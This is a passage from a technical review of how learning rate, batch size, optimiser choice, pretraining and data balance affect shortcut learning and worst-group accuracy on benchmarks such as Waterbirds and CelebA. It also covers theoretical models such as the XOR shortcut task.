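There are two equilibria. If all the images follow the core strategy, each has a payoff of 1.02, and if all follow the shortcut strategy, each has a payoff of 0.90. In neither case would an image's payoff rise if it alone switched. The shortcut equilibrium has the lower payoff, but the shortcut strategy is safer because its average payoff against an even mixture of the two kinds of update is 0.54, compared with 0.41 for the core strategy.

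Game theorists call the equilibrium that gives higher payoffs "payoff-dominant" and the safer one "risk-dominant". Li, Gai and Zhang model a population in which the strategy with the higher payoff spreads, but members occasionally switch strategies at random. As these random switches become rare, the population spends nearly all its time on the shortcut under full-batch descent and on the core feature under SGD.

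Small batches can plausibly help a population escape the safer equilibrium because their composition varies. If 20% of the images follow the core strategy, the full batch always has that share, but about 3% of random batches of four contain at least three such images. Updates from those batches mainly strengthen the core subnetwork, and the images that follow the core strategy then receive the high payoff.

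The shortcut's advantage in this payoff table is also short-lived. Once the shortcut subnetwork has reached a level of 0.5, with the core subnetwork still untrained, the core strategy also has the higher payoff against an even mixture, 0.44 to 0.30. In gradient starvation, a well-trained shortcut leaves little gradient for anything else. This does not happen in the game, partly because of its assumptions about the two subnetworks.

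### The assumption of ready-made subnetworks

Li, Gai and Zhang assume that early in training the hidden units have already split into separate core and shortcut subnetworks. They also assume that each subnetwork can already distinguish the values of its own feature, and that the connections between the two have little effect in the long run. Under these assumptions, the rest of training only determines which subnetwork dominates the output.

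For Waterbirds, this assumes away much of the problem. If part of the network could already recognise a waterbird against any background, giving that part more influence would be fairly easy. In the accounts based on gradient starvation, the network has not yet built such a detector and gets too little gradient to do so. The game can't show whether SGD would help build one.

Some evidence supports a split between core and shortcut subnetworks. Li, Gai and Zhang cite Qiu and colleagues for the claim that distinct subnetworks often form during training. Barsbey and colleagues found that most units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 could be sorted by whether they responded more to the digit or to its colour. But responding more to one feature is a much weaker condition than belonging to a separate subnetwork. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that deeper layers lose core features, which is hard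 to reconcile with a core subnetwork that the shortcut leaves intact.

The rule by which images change strategy is another assumption. In real training, the current weights and the loss function determine an image's gradient, and nothing in SGD directly makes one image copy another whose loss fell faster. The model also keeps the angle between each strategy and the update direction constant throughout training, although the theory is meant to explain how features change.

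Researchers could test the first assumption by saving copies of a network during its first few epochs and retraining only the last layer of each on images without the colour shortcut. If accuracy was high for a copy saved while the original network still relied on colour, the core feature would already be available and SGD would only have to give it more weight. If accuracy stayed low, the network would still have to learn the feature, and the theory would need an explanation of how minibatches help with that.

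## Fine-tuning pretrained networks on Waterbirds and CelebA

Li, Gai and Zhang assume in their game that part of the network can already recognise the core feature, which is roughly true of a pretrained network. Most researchers who work on Waterbirds and CelebA fine-tune a network pretrained on ImageNet, meaning that they continue training it on birds or faces. The learning rate then also affects how far the network moves away from its original features.

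Fine-tuning usually uses much lower learning rates than training from scratch. Barsbey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch at rates of up to 0.25, whereas rates of 0.00001 to 0.001 are typical in fine-tuning. The learning rate may also have less effect on shortcuts in fine-tuning. When Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a Swin Transformer on CelebA, worst-group accuracy varied by only 7 points across a thousandfold range of rates.

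### What tuning does for ordinary training

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with SGD and tuned ordinary training as thoroughly as the methods designed to improve on it. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, with learning rates of 0.00001, 0.0001 or 0.001. They ran each combination five times and kept the settings and epoch that gave the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Ordinary training reached 85.5% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 79.7% on the worst group of CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues had reported 60.0% and 41.1%.

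One competing method was Sagawa and colleagues' Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. For example, the average loss might be 0.05 for landbirds on land, 0.1 for waterbirds on water, 0.3 for landbirds on water and 1.2 for waterbirds on land. Ordinary training weights the groups by their size, so the overall loss would be only about 0.08, and waterbirds on land would contribute 17% of it. Group DRO would instead try to reduce the loss of 1.2 for waterbirds on land. In practice, it keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high losses.

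Unlike Group DRO, Just Train Twice needs no group labels for the training images. It trains a network briefly, collects the images that this network misclassifies, and trains a second network on a dataset that contains several copies of each. If the first network relies on the shortcut, most of the images it misclassifies should be shortcut-conflicting. Barsbey and colleagues think large steps reweight the data in a similar way within a single run.

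Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, compared the same methods with a much weaker version of ordinary training. They also proposed last-layer retraining, which fits a new output layer to a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in both studies, in percent:

| Method | Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues | CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues | Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues | CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues |
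|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 85.5 | 79.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 85.6 | 75.6 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 87.1 | 86.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9 | 88.3 | | |

In a comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, Group DRO beats ordinary training by 17 points on Waterbirds and 42 on CelebA. In a comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, its lead is only 2 and 7 points, and Just Train Twice doesn't beat ordinary training on either dataset. Much of the apparent benefit of these methods may therefore come from tuning them on validation data with group labels, since ordinary training was not tuned this way in the first comparison.

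Small differences in the table mean little. CelebA's test set contains only 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 80% on that group has a standard error of about 3 points from the choice of test images alone.

### How much of the gain comes from the rate

Idrissi and colleagues conclude that the methods are most sensitive to the learning rate, because the five best runs often used the same one. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Across seven methods and four datasets (two of images and two of text), the five best runs shared a learning rate in 8 of 28 cases and a weight decay in 5. But they tried only three learning rates, compared with five values of weight decay. Five random picks would all match about once in 81 cases for the learning rate and once in 625 for weight decay, so the agreement on weight decay is at least as striking. Neither count measures how many points of accuracy depend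 on the setting.

The largest learning rate was not the best either. For ordinary training, the best run on both Waterbirds and CelebA used 0.0001. On Waterbirds, the reported average and spread imply that four of the five best runs used 0.0001 and one used 0.00001. On CelebA, three used 0.001 and two used 0.0001. Group DRO did best at 0.00001 on both datasets.

The best Waterbirds run also used batches of only four images, which fits the idea that minibatch noise helps. But the search changed the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and stopping point together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

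### Choosing a rate without group labels

How well a tuned learning rate works depends on the measure used to tune it. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training fell by 15.6 points, averaged over the four datasets. Group DRO lost 14.9 points and Just Train Twice lost 19.7.

Only 182 of the 19,867 photographs in CelebA's validation set show blond men, so accuracy on this group has little effect on the average. Suppose one learning rate gives 96% accuracy on the other three groups and 80% on blond men, while another gives 96.5% and 45%. Average accuracy is 95.9% for the first network and 96.0% for the second, so choosing by average accuracy favours the second, which misclassifies more than half of the blond men.

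Average validation accuracy is a safer guide on Waterbirds because half of the birds in each validation class appear on the wrong background, unlike in the training set. A network that relies on the background therefore scores poorly. This penalty would be much weaker with a validation set held out from the training data, or if the Waterbirds validation groups were weighted by their share of the training set.

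Class labels can partly replace group labels. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) used worst-class accuracy to choose between ways of balancing the data, and the choice was the same as with worst-group accuracy on both image datasets. On CelebA, blond men make up 6% of the blond validation photographs but only 0.9% of the whole validation set, so failures on them lower the blond class's accuracy more than the overall accuracy. Worst-class accuracy might also help in choosing a learning rate, but LaBonte and colleagues kept the rate fixed.

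### Class balance, training length and model size

Both datasets have unequal classes as well as unequal groups. Waterbirds has 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, and CelebA has 5.7 photographs of people without blond hair for every photograph of a blond person. LaBonte and colleagues compared three ways of balancing the classes. Subsetting removes images from the larger class until both classes are the same size. Upsampling draws images from the smaller class more often, and upweighting gives the loss on those images more weight.

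Subsetting helped on CelebA and hurt on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it keeps all 1,387 blond men and removes over 80% of the photographs without blond hair, which raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%. On Waterbirds, most of the removed images show landbirds on land, but the number of landbirds on water also falls from 184 to about 56, leaving the network very few examples of landbirds on the wrong background.

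On CelebA, worst-group accuracy under upsampling and upweighting collapsed as training went on, until these methods did no better than training without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the network memorised the blond men, whom upsampling shows far more often than other people. Stopping at the right epoch appeared to prevent the collapse, but finding that epoch requires a suitable validation measure.

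A larger learning rate usually takes a network further in the same number of epochs. If worst-group accuracy rises and then falls during training, a sweep with a fixed number of epochs may therefore partly measure how far each network has progressed through that rise and fall. LaBonte and colleagues trained every network with AdamW from an initial rate of 0.00001, so their results don't show whether a larger rate would prevent the collapse or only make it happen sooner.

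They also fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, a convolutional network, with 3 million to 88 million weights. Larger networks generally did better on the worst group if the classes were suitably balanced. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable balancing method, larger networks did no better or did worse. With the best method, the largest network reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on Waterbirds and 74.1% on CelebA. Both figures are lower than Idrissi and colleagues got with a smaller network, a ResNet-50 that they tuned and stopped early.

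### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining can show whether a network has learned the core feature but isn't using it. Kirichenko and colleagues freeze every other layer and fit a new last layer to held-out images. Taking equal numbers from each group leaves 532 images for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced sets and average the weights.

A network with two units in its last hidden layer shows how this can help. One unit outputs +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the other outputs +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. If the output layer gives them weights of 1 and 1.5, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the network calls it a landbird. In the balanced images, the background carries no information about the class, so refitting the output layer brings the background unit's weight close to zero. The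 same bird now scores above zero, although neither unit has changed.

On real images, the gains were 18 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA. In another test, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test birds with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for a network trained on ordinary Waterbirds images, and from 38.4% to 94% for one that had seen no conflicting images. Both recognised the birds almost as well as a network trained on grey backgrounds, which scored 95.5%.

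Pretraining explains much of this. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer on Waterbirds. It reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. Fine-tuning the other layers on Waterbirds beforehand raised this only to 92.9%. For a larger network pretrained on more images, accuracy was 94.0% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it. Waterbirds is therefore a poor test of whether any training method, including a large learning rate, helps a network learn new features.

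Kirichenko and colleagues also found usable core features in networks without pretraining. On a two-class MNIST-CIFAR dataset, they could accurately identify the vehicle from a network's last hidden layer when the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images. They could not when the digit always matched, so images in which the digit and vehicle conflict matter more when the network has to learn the core feature from scratch.

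Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can discard useful information before its last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy by fitting the new classifier to features from all the layers. A low score after last-layer retraining therefore doesn't prove that the network never learned the core feature.

### Better features or better use of them

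If last-layer retraining works this well, a large learning rate might raise worst-group accuracy without improving the features. Group DRO seems to raise it largely without improving them. On Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with Group DRO. After they retrained the last layer of both networks, the ordinary one reached 91.1% and the Group DRO one 90.0%, so the features from ordinary training were at least as good.

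Weight decay is a closer comparison because, like the learning rate, it is a general training setting. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy, about 5 points below the best, but they had the highest after their last layers were retrained. Stronger weight decay made the output layer rely less on gender without improving the features beneath it. Barsbey and colleagues found that a weight penalty and a large learning rate raised unbiased accuracy by similar amounts in networks trained from scratch, so accuracy gains alone don't show that large learning rates improve features.

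Their class-selectivity results are better evidence for that claim because they come from the last hidden layer. However, a network can represent the core feature without selective units. Retraining the last layer of each network in their sweep on the same balanced images would settle this. If the gap between small and large learning rates closed, the learning rate would mainly have changed how the output layer weights the features.

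*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, December 2025) reassessed the retraining results by varying the ratio of minority to majority images in both the training set and the held-out set. Retraining helped substantially only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and made things worse when it was less balanced. The final accuracy was close to what ordinary training achieved on data with the same balance, so fitting a last layer separately has no particular advantage in removing a shortcut.

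This doesn't undermine the evidence that the core feature is present, since a linear layer couldn't recover a feature that the earlier layers had lost. But it does suggest why reweighting might be enough in a pretrained network. Hill and colleagues argue that one method, automatic feature reweighting, succeeds because it gives extra weight to held-out images that the original network gets wrong, which effectively balances the groups. If large steps also make conflicting images dominate the gradient, they could shift the output layer towards the bird in much the same way, provided they did so before the network memorised those images.

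Hill and colleagues also note that little theory supports the assumption that ordinary training learns both core features and shortcuts. The theory in the earlier *Freeze then Train* (2022) guarantees usable core features only if they predict the label with less noise than the shortcut does. Waterbirds meets this condition, because the bird determines the label and the background mismatches it in 5% of the images. In two-class Colored MNIST, the digit's shape mismatches the label in a quarter of the images and its colour does so in fewer, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

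### Does Adam rely less on simple features?

The optimiser also affects step sizes. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. If two weights have steady gradients of 1 and 0.01, SGD moves the first a hundred times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by about the same amount. This could counteract gradient starvation if the weights for the core feature are the ones with small gradients.

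*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a two-layer network. One class in the data forms a single cluster and the other forms two, so the ideal boundary between them is bent. Gradient descent learns a straight boundary that uses only one of the two informative inputs, while a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient learns a bent boundary that uses both. The proof for gradient descent assumes infinitely small steps, so it doesn't show whether large steps would narrow the difference between the two methods.

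On the image benchmarks, the difference was small. Worst-group accuracy, with its standard deviation over four runs, was:

| Dataset | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 71.95% ± 0.94 | 73.44% ± 2.57 |
| CelebA | 67.64% ± 3.09 | 68.19% ± 2.66 |

Vasudeva and colleagues describe Adam as significantly better across these two datasets and two text datasets. That is a fair description of the text results, where Adam led by 13 and 26 points, but the gaps in the table for Waterbirds and CelebA are both smaller than the spread between runs. The tuning also favoured Adam. SGD used fixed learning rates from earlier work, 0.001 on Waterbirds and 0.0001 on CelebA, while Adam used the best combination of two learning rates and two weight decay values.

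Better tuning of SGD matters more than the switch to Adam. Idrissi and colleagues got 12 points more from SGD on CelebA with the same network, learning rate and batch size. The most obvious difference is that their weight decay was a thousand times as strong. On Waterbirds, they got almost 14 points more with a tenth of the learning rate, but their batches were 32 times smaller, so the ratio of learning rate to batch size was about three times as high. The minibatch-noise account would predict this gain, although their weight decay was again stronger.

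Adam had a larger lead on two-class MNIST-CIFAR, where Vasudeva and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. When the digit predicted the correct class for 95% of the training images, worst-group accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Retraining the last layer raised these to 71.0% and 84.7%, so the features learned with Adam were more useful.

The learning rate could explain a good part of the gap here. SGD started at 0.001 and Adam at 0.0001, and both rates fell during training. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, but 0.0001 is in the middle of the range that Barsbey and colleagues used for Adam on Colored MNIST. With SGD on ten-class MNIST-CIFAR, their ResNet-18 gained 21 points across a range of rates up to 0.25. SGD at 0.001 is therefore a weak baseline. The two versions of the dataset differ too much to say how many of the 13 points a larger SGD rate would recover.

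The learning rate probably doesn't explain the whole difference between Adam and SGD. In a task with strings of +1 and −1, Vasudeva and colleagues swept the rates of both optimisers, and Adam still reached 97.9% test accuracy against 89.6% for SGD. With three other ways of setting the initial weights, Adam's lead shrank to between 2 and 3 points. They also put a coloured patch in the corner of MNIST digits and swapped the colours at test time. A two-layer network scored 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam. They report no sweep for that experiment, but SGD's rate of 0.1 was not small.

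### The risk to pretrained features

Large early steps do little damage to a network that starts from random weights, because it has few learned features to lose. In a pretrained network, they can erase features that the network cannot relearn from a small dataset. Izmailov and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained from random weights on Waterbirds, a small dataset, was not competitive, even after last-layer retraining. Pretraining helped much less on CelebA, which is over thirty times as large. A learning rate high enough to erase the pretrained features should therefore do more harm on Waterbirds than on CelebA.

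The tuning results fit this pattern, since a learning rate of 0.001 appears among the five best ordinary runs on CelebA but not on Waterbirds. This is weak evidence, because a poor run at 0.001 could have other causes, such as overfitting or an unlucky combination of settings. A more direct check would be to fine-tune a ResNet-50 at a large rate, retrain its last layer, and compare its score with the 88.2% that Izmailov and colleagues got without any fine-tuning. A lower score would mean that fine-tuning had made the features worse.

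Fine-tuning learning rates may also be too small for some of the proposed mechanisms. At a rate of 0.0001, full-batch gradient descent becomes unstable only when the sharpness exceeds 20,000. Sharpness peaked at about 2,200 in the VGG network that Cohen and colleagues trained from scratch with extremely small steps. Small batches lower the threshold, and a pretrained ResNet-50 may have a different sharpness, but catapults seem less likely here than at a rate of 0.1. Minibatch noise, as measured by the ratio of learning rate to batch size, is also weaker. The ratio was 0.000025 in the best Waterbirds run by Idrissi and colleagues. In Barsbey and colleagues' standard runs, it was 0.00001 at the small learning rate (0.001) and 0.001 at the large one (0.1), so even this noisy fine-tuning run is closer to their small-rate runs.

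## A model in which SGD keeps the shortcut

The clearest theoretical result against SGD also applies to small learning rates and weak minibatch noise, both common in fine-tuning. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved that a two-layer network can learn a shortcut so thoroughly that it misclassifies nearly every conflicting example. SGD favours the core feature in *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, but that result concerns different learning rates and batch sizes. LaBonte and Muthukumar also assume that conflicting examples are very rare.

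### The XOR task

Each example is a list of d bits, written as +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two bits, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. The third bit is the shortcut, and it matches the label except in a share λ of the examples. The other bits are random. With λ = 10%, the task looks like this:

| First bit | Second bit | Label | Third bit in 90% of cases | Third bit in 10% of cases |
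|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Neither of the first two bits predicts the label on its own. For instance, examples with a first bit of +1 are split evenly between the two labels. The third bit alone predicts the label with 90% accuracy.

Each unit in the network takes a weighted sum of the bits, applies a ReLU and multiplies the result by an output weight. A unit with weights of 1 and −1 on the first two bits responds only to the second row of the table, and four such units can compute XOR. Every batch is newly drawn, so the network can't lower its training loss by memorising examples.

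### Three phases of training

The third bit correlates with the label, so its weight gets a steady push from the first step. The push towards XOR depends on the weights a unit already has on the first two bits, which are tiny at the start. Both features then grow exponentially at similar rates, but the shortcut begins this growth larger by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithms.

The table gives rough lengths for the phases, calculated from LaBonte and Muthukumar's formulas but leaving out the unknown constants. It assumes d = 100, a learning rate of 0.05 and initial weight vectors of length 0.01.

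| Phase | Steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | 4 | each unit's weight on the third bit takes the same sign as its output weight |
| Ib | 31 | the weights on the third bit grow exponentially until the network simply follows that bit |
| II | 150 | the shortcut's growth slows, and the push towards XOR shrinks |

In phase II, a unit's weight w on the third bit changes at each step by roughly

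ηw(1 − λ − q)

where η is the learning rate and q is the probability the network gives to the shortcut's class. The weight grows as long as the network is less confident than the shortcut is reliable. For λ = 10%, growth stops at a probability of 90%, or a margin of ln 9 ≈ 2.2, the same balance point as in the linear example of confident mistakes. Meanwhile, the push towards XOR falls exponentially as the margin on aligned examples rises. This is gradient starvation again, but in a network whose features change during training.

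The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C) for some large constant C, training reaches a point where

accuracy on aligned examples ≥ 1 − d^(−C)

accuracy on conflicting examples ≤ d^(−C)

As d grows, the first tends to 1 and the second to 0. Random guessing would get half of the conflicting examples right.

The network reaches this point at about the time it would have learned XOR if there had been no shortcut. The theorem doesn't cover longer training. By the end of phase II, the shortcut's margin is only of order ln ln d, which is about 2 even for d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image.

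### What the conditions leave out

The proof needs a small learning rate, enormous batches and a share of conflicting examples that vanishes as d grows. The middle column of this table evaluates the limits at d = 100, again without constants:

| Condition | Limit at d = 100 | LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate far below 1/(ln d)³ | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Batch size far above d(ln d)⁶/θ², where θ is the length of the initial weight vectors | 9.5 billion | 5,000 |
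| Conflicting share far below 1/ln d | 22% | 10% |

The simulation breaks the first two conditions if they are read literally, yet the phases still appear, so the failure probably extends beyond the settings that the proof covers. The third limit falls very slowly as d grows. At d = 3,072 it is still 12%, so the 2.5% used in some image benchmarks isn't obviously outside the theorem's range.

But neither the proof nor the simulation includes large, noisy steps. The penalty that Smith and colleagues derived grows with the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Under the theorem's conditions, this ratio falls faster than 1/d. In the simulation it is 0.00001, the same as in Barsbey and colleagues' standard runs at a learning rate of 0.001, where shortcut use was high. The networks are too different for an exact comparison, but the theorem clearly describes training at small rates, so it doesn't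 refute the results at large rates.

SGD keeps the shortcut in this model, so it does not protect against shortcuts at every setting. If SGD helps, the size of the steps or the noise must be responsible. Smaller batches might not stop the XOR network from keeping the shortcut, because Vyas and colleagues found that the advantage of small batches disappeared when training used fresh data.

### When conflicting examples stay common

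Only phase II of the proof requires a vanishing share, which keeps the shortcut growing. With a constant share, the shortcut stops growing at its balance point, and the core feature has time to catch up.

Simulations with ten units behaved this way. When the share of conflicting examples was large enough, several units learned XOR around step 500, while the weights on the shortcut rose and then fell. The network still kept the shortcut, because its units split into one set for XOR and another for the third bit. The XOR set was larger when conflicting examples were more common. In a wider network of 50 units, the average margin on conflicting examples became positive, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary and show single training runs.

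They also analyse an idealised version with one unit. Once the shortcut is at its balance point, the core weight grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ)

per unit of training time, which is the learning rate times the number of steps. The next table applies this formula to a core weight that starts at 0.001. The last column comes from the update rule for the shortcut weight, in which a step near the balance point overshoots only if the learning rate is above 1/R.

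| Conflicting share | Shortcut's margin at balance | Steps until the core weight is larger, at a learning rate of 0.05 | Learning rate needed to overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 370 | 2.5 |
| 2.5% | 3.7 | 850 | 5.6 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 1,700 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 11,400 | 72 |

In this model, therefore, when conflicting examples are rare, the core feature grows more slowly and the loss is flatter around the balance point, so it takes larger steps to make the shortcut oscillate. The flattening may be weaker in image classifiers, where many other features contribute to the curvature.

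LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that overshooting the balance point made the shortcut weights fall in their simulations. That is unlikely at a learning rate of 0.05, because in their lemma the weight approaches the balance point without passing it. A better explanation is in their appendix, which shows that a growing core feature pushes the shortcut weight below its balance point.

The simulations also understate how much a network would rely on the shortcut when trained on a real dataset. They use fresh data throughout training, so the network keeps seeing new examples that conflict with the shortcut. A fixed training set contains only a few such examples, and the network can memorise them.

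### Simpler shortcuts and slower core features

Qiu and colleagues ran broader experiments on Boolean data. In one family of tasks, the core feature and the shortcut are both parities (products of several bits). The XOR task is the case with two core bits and one shortcut bit, while a typical task had ten core bits and four shortcut bits. The researchers trained two-layer networks with 100 units on fresh data, using a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 64.

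Simpler shortcuts generally delayed the core feature more, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused some delay. The delay was small until the shortcut was right about 80% of the time, and then rose steeply. Even at 99%, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. With a limited training set, slower learning led to worse final performance.

Qiu and colleagues explain the delay with a calculation. Once the shortcut has reached its balance point, the gradient towards the core feature is 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be if the shortcut were uninformative. This factor is 0.36 when 10% of examples conflict with the shortcut and 0.04 when 1% do. LaBonte and Muthukumar's growth rate R contains the same factor.

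The shortcut persisted after the network had learned the core feature, except when the shortcut was only weakly correlated with the label. At 60% agreement, it faded. Persistence makes sense because the shortcut still lowers the loss on most examples. If the shortcut conflicts with the label on 10% of examples, the contribution to the margin that minimizes the loss is 2.2 when the network has not learned the core feature, and it falls as the core margin grows. The loss formula used by Qiu and colleagues gives a limit of ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.1, although they write that the contribution would reach zero with unlimited core confidence. With a core margin of 5, aligned examples would have a margin of about 6.1 and conflicting ones about 3.9, so a network can keep a shortcut and still classify both groups correctly.

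On Waterbirds, mostly different units learned the bird and the background, as with the two features in the XOR simulations. Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer to predict either the bird or the background. The bird classifier relied on 135 units and the background classifier on 72, with only 6 in common. This separation helps explain why last-layer retraining works.

The other family of tasks uses staircase functions, which add up products of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on, and take the sign of the total. Learning the short products helps a network learn the longer ones. When a 14-bit staircase was the core feature and a 7-bit staircase the shortcut, networks learned both at once, with no clear period of relying on the shortcut alone.

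This is a problem for methods that use early mistakes to find conflicting examples. On a harder version of dominoes, with cats and dogs as the core classes and cars and trucks as the shortcut, the two-stage methods that Qiu and colleagues tested did poorly at identifying these examples. The same problem may limit Barsbey and colleagues' mechanism, which starts from confident mistakes on conflicting examples. Qiu and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks have unusually easy shortcuts, and most of the evidence on large learning rates comes from such benchmarks. Double MNIST, whose shortcut is also a digit, is a partial exception.

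### Early learning and the learning rate

Barsbey and colleagues write that networks learn simple shortcuts first "regardless of LR", meaning the learning rate. They cite a theorem from Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*. The theorem concerns a two-layer network trained with full-batch gradient descent on squared error. Each input is the sum of a core vector, a shortcut vector and noise. With two balanced classes, the contributions of the features to the output after t early steps are approximately

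core feature: K · ηt · |v_c|²

shortcut: K · ηt · |v_s|² · (1 − 2λ)

where v_c and v_s are the two vectors and K is the same constant in both lines. The learning rate cancels when one contribution is divided by the other, so it affects how soon the features appear but not which is stronger.

The share of conflicting examples also matters little at this stage. If the shortcut vector is twice as long as the core vector, the shortcut contributes 3.8 times as much as the core feature at a share of 2.5% and 4 times as much at a share of zero. If the vectors are equally long, the core feature contributes slightly more at a share of 2.5%, so the shortcut has to be strong as well as predictive to dominate early training.

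When the shortcut dominates, it moves the outputs for aligned examples towards their labels and the outputs for conflicting examples away from theirs. Yang and colleagues use this separation in their method, SPARE, which groups the images in each class by the network's output after the first epoch or two, then samples the smaller groups more often. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 62.6% to 91.6%, which suggests that the early separation also happens in deep networks.

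But the theorem requires the learning rate η to be far below d. Inputs are scaled so that the curvature is of order 1/d, which makes the stability limit, 2 divided by the curvature, of order d. The condition therefore excludes the rates that cause catapults. Barsbey and colleagues did observe early reliance on colour at a learning rate of 0.1, so their claim may still be right, but the support at large rates comes from their experiment, not the theorem.

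A second theorem from Yang and colleagues describes the network somewhat later in training, once its linear approximation has converged. If the shortcut's ratio of noise to strength is much lower than the core feature's, the network's output depends almost entirely on the shortcut for most examples. The proof, like LaBonte and Muthukumar's, assumes that the share of conflicting examples in the data approaches zero.

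### Batches with no conflicting images

At a share of 2.5%, the chance that a random batch of 100 contains no conflicting image is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%. It rises quickly as the share falls:

| Conflicting share | Batches of 100 with no conflicting image | Push towards the core feature, relative to an uninformative shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 0.36 |
| 2.5% | 8% | 0.10 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.02 |
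| 0.1% | 90% | 0.004 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 |

The last column gives Qiu and colleagues' factor, which assumes the shortcut is at its balance point. Even on standard benchmarks, most batches can lack the rarest groups. Barsbey and colleagues used batches of 16 for Waterbirds, and about 83% of random batches of that size contain no waterbird on land.

Confident mistakes can reweight a batch only if it contains a conflicting image. Otherwise every image supports the shortcut, however large the logits are. In a batch of 100, the gradient turns against the shortcut only once the shortcut's margin exceeds ln 99 ≈ 4.6 if one image conflicts, or ln 9 ≈ 2.2 if ten do.

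The minibatch penalty also weakens as conflicting examples become rarer. It depends on how much their share varies between batches, and that variance is about 24 times smaller at a share of 0.1% than at 2.5%. Opposing signals and a preference for sparse solutions also work against a shortcut only if it sometimes points to the wrong class.

The oscillation model of Lu and colleagues is an exception, since it has no conflicting examples. However, it uses squared error, which gives the output a fixed target that it can overshoot. Cross-entropy has no such target once the network classifies every image correctly.

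### A training set without conflicting images

If every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird on land, a network that uses only the background can bring its training loss as close to zero as one that recognises the birds. Most of the proposed mechanisms then give no reason to expect a large learning rate to favour the bird over the background. A large learning rate could still change which features the network learns, but it wouldn't reliably shift the network towards the bird.

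The MNIST-CIFAR networks of Shah and colleagues and of Kirichenko and colleagues failed to use the vehicle under these conditions, but neither experiment tested whether a very large learning rate would change this. In Barsbey and colleagues' four main image datasets, at least 2.5% of the training images conflict with the shortcut, so their sweeps don't show how far the benefit of large learning rates extends below that share. If the benefit depends on conflicting images, it should shrink as they become rarer and disappear when there are none, but if oscillation alone can add the core feature, some of the benefit should remain even without them.

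Pretraining is more promising here, because the network can learn about birds from other images. Qiu and colleagues found that, on dominoes, pretrained networks relied much less on the shortcut than networks trained from scratch, even when the correlation was strong. But something would still have to make the network use what it learned about birds instead of the background, such as a few pictures of waterbirds on land.
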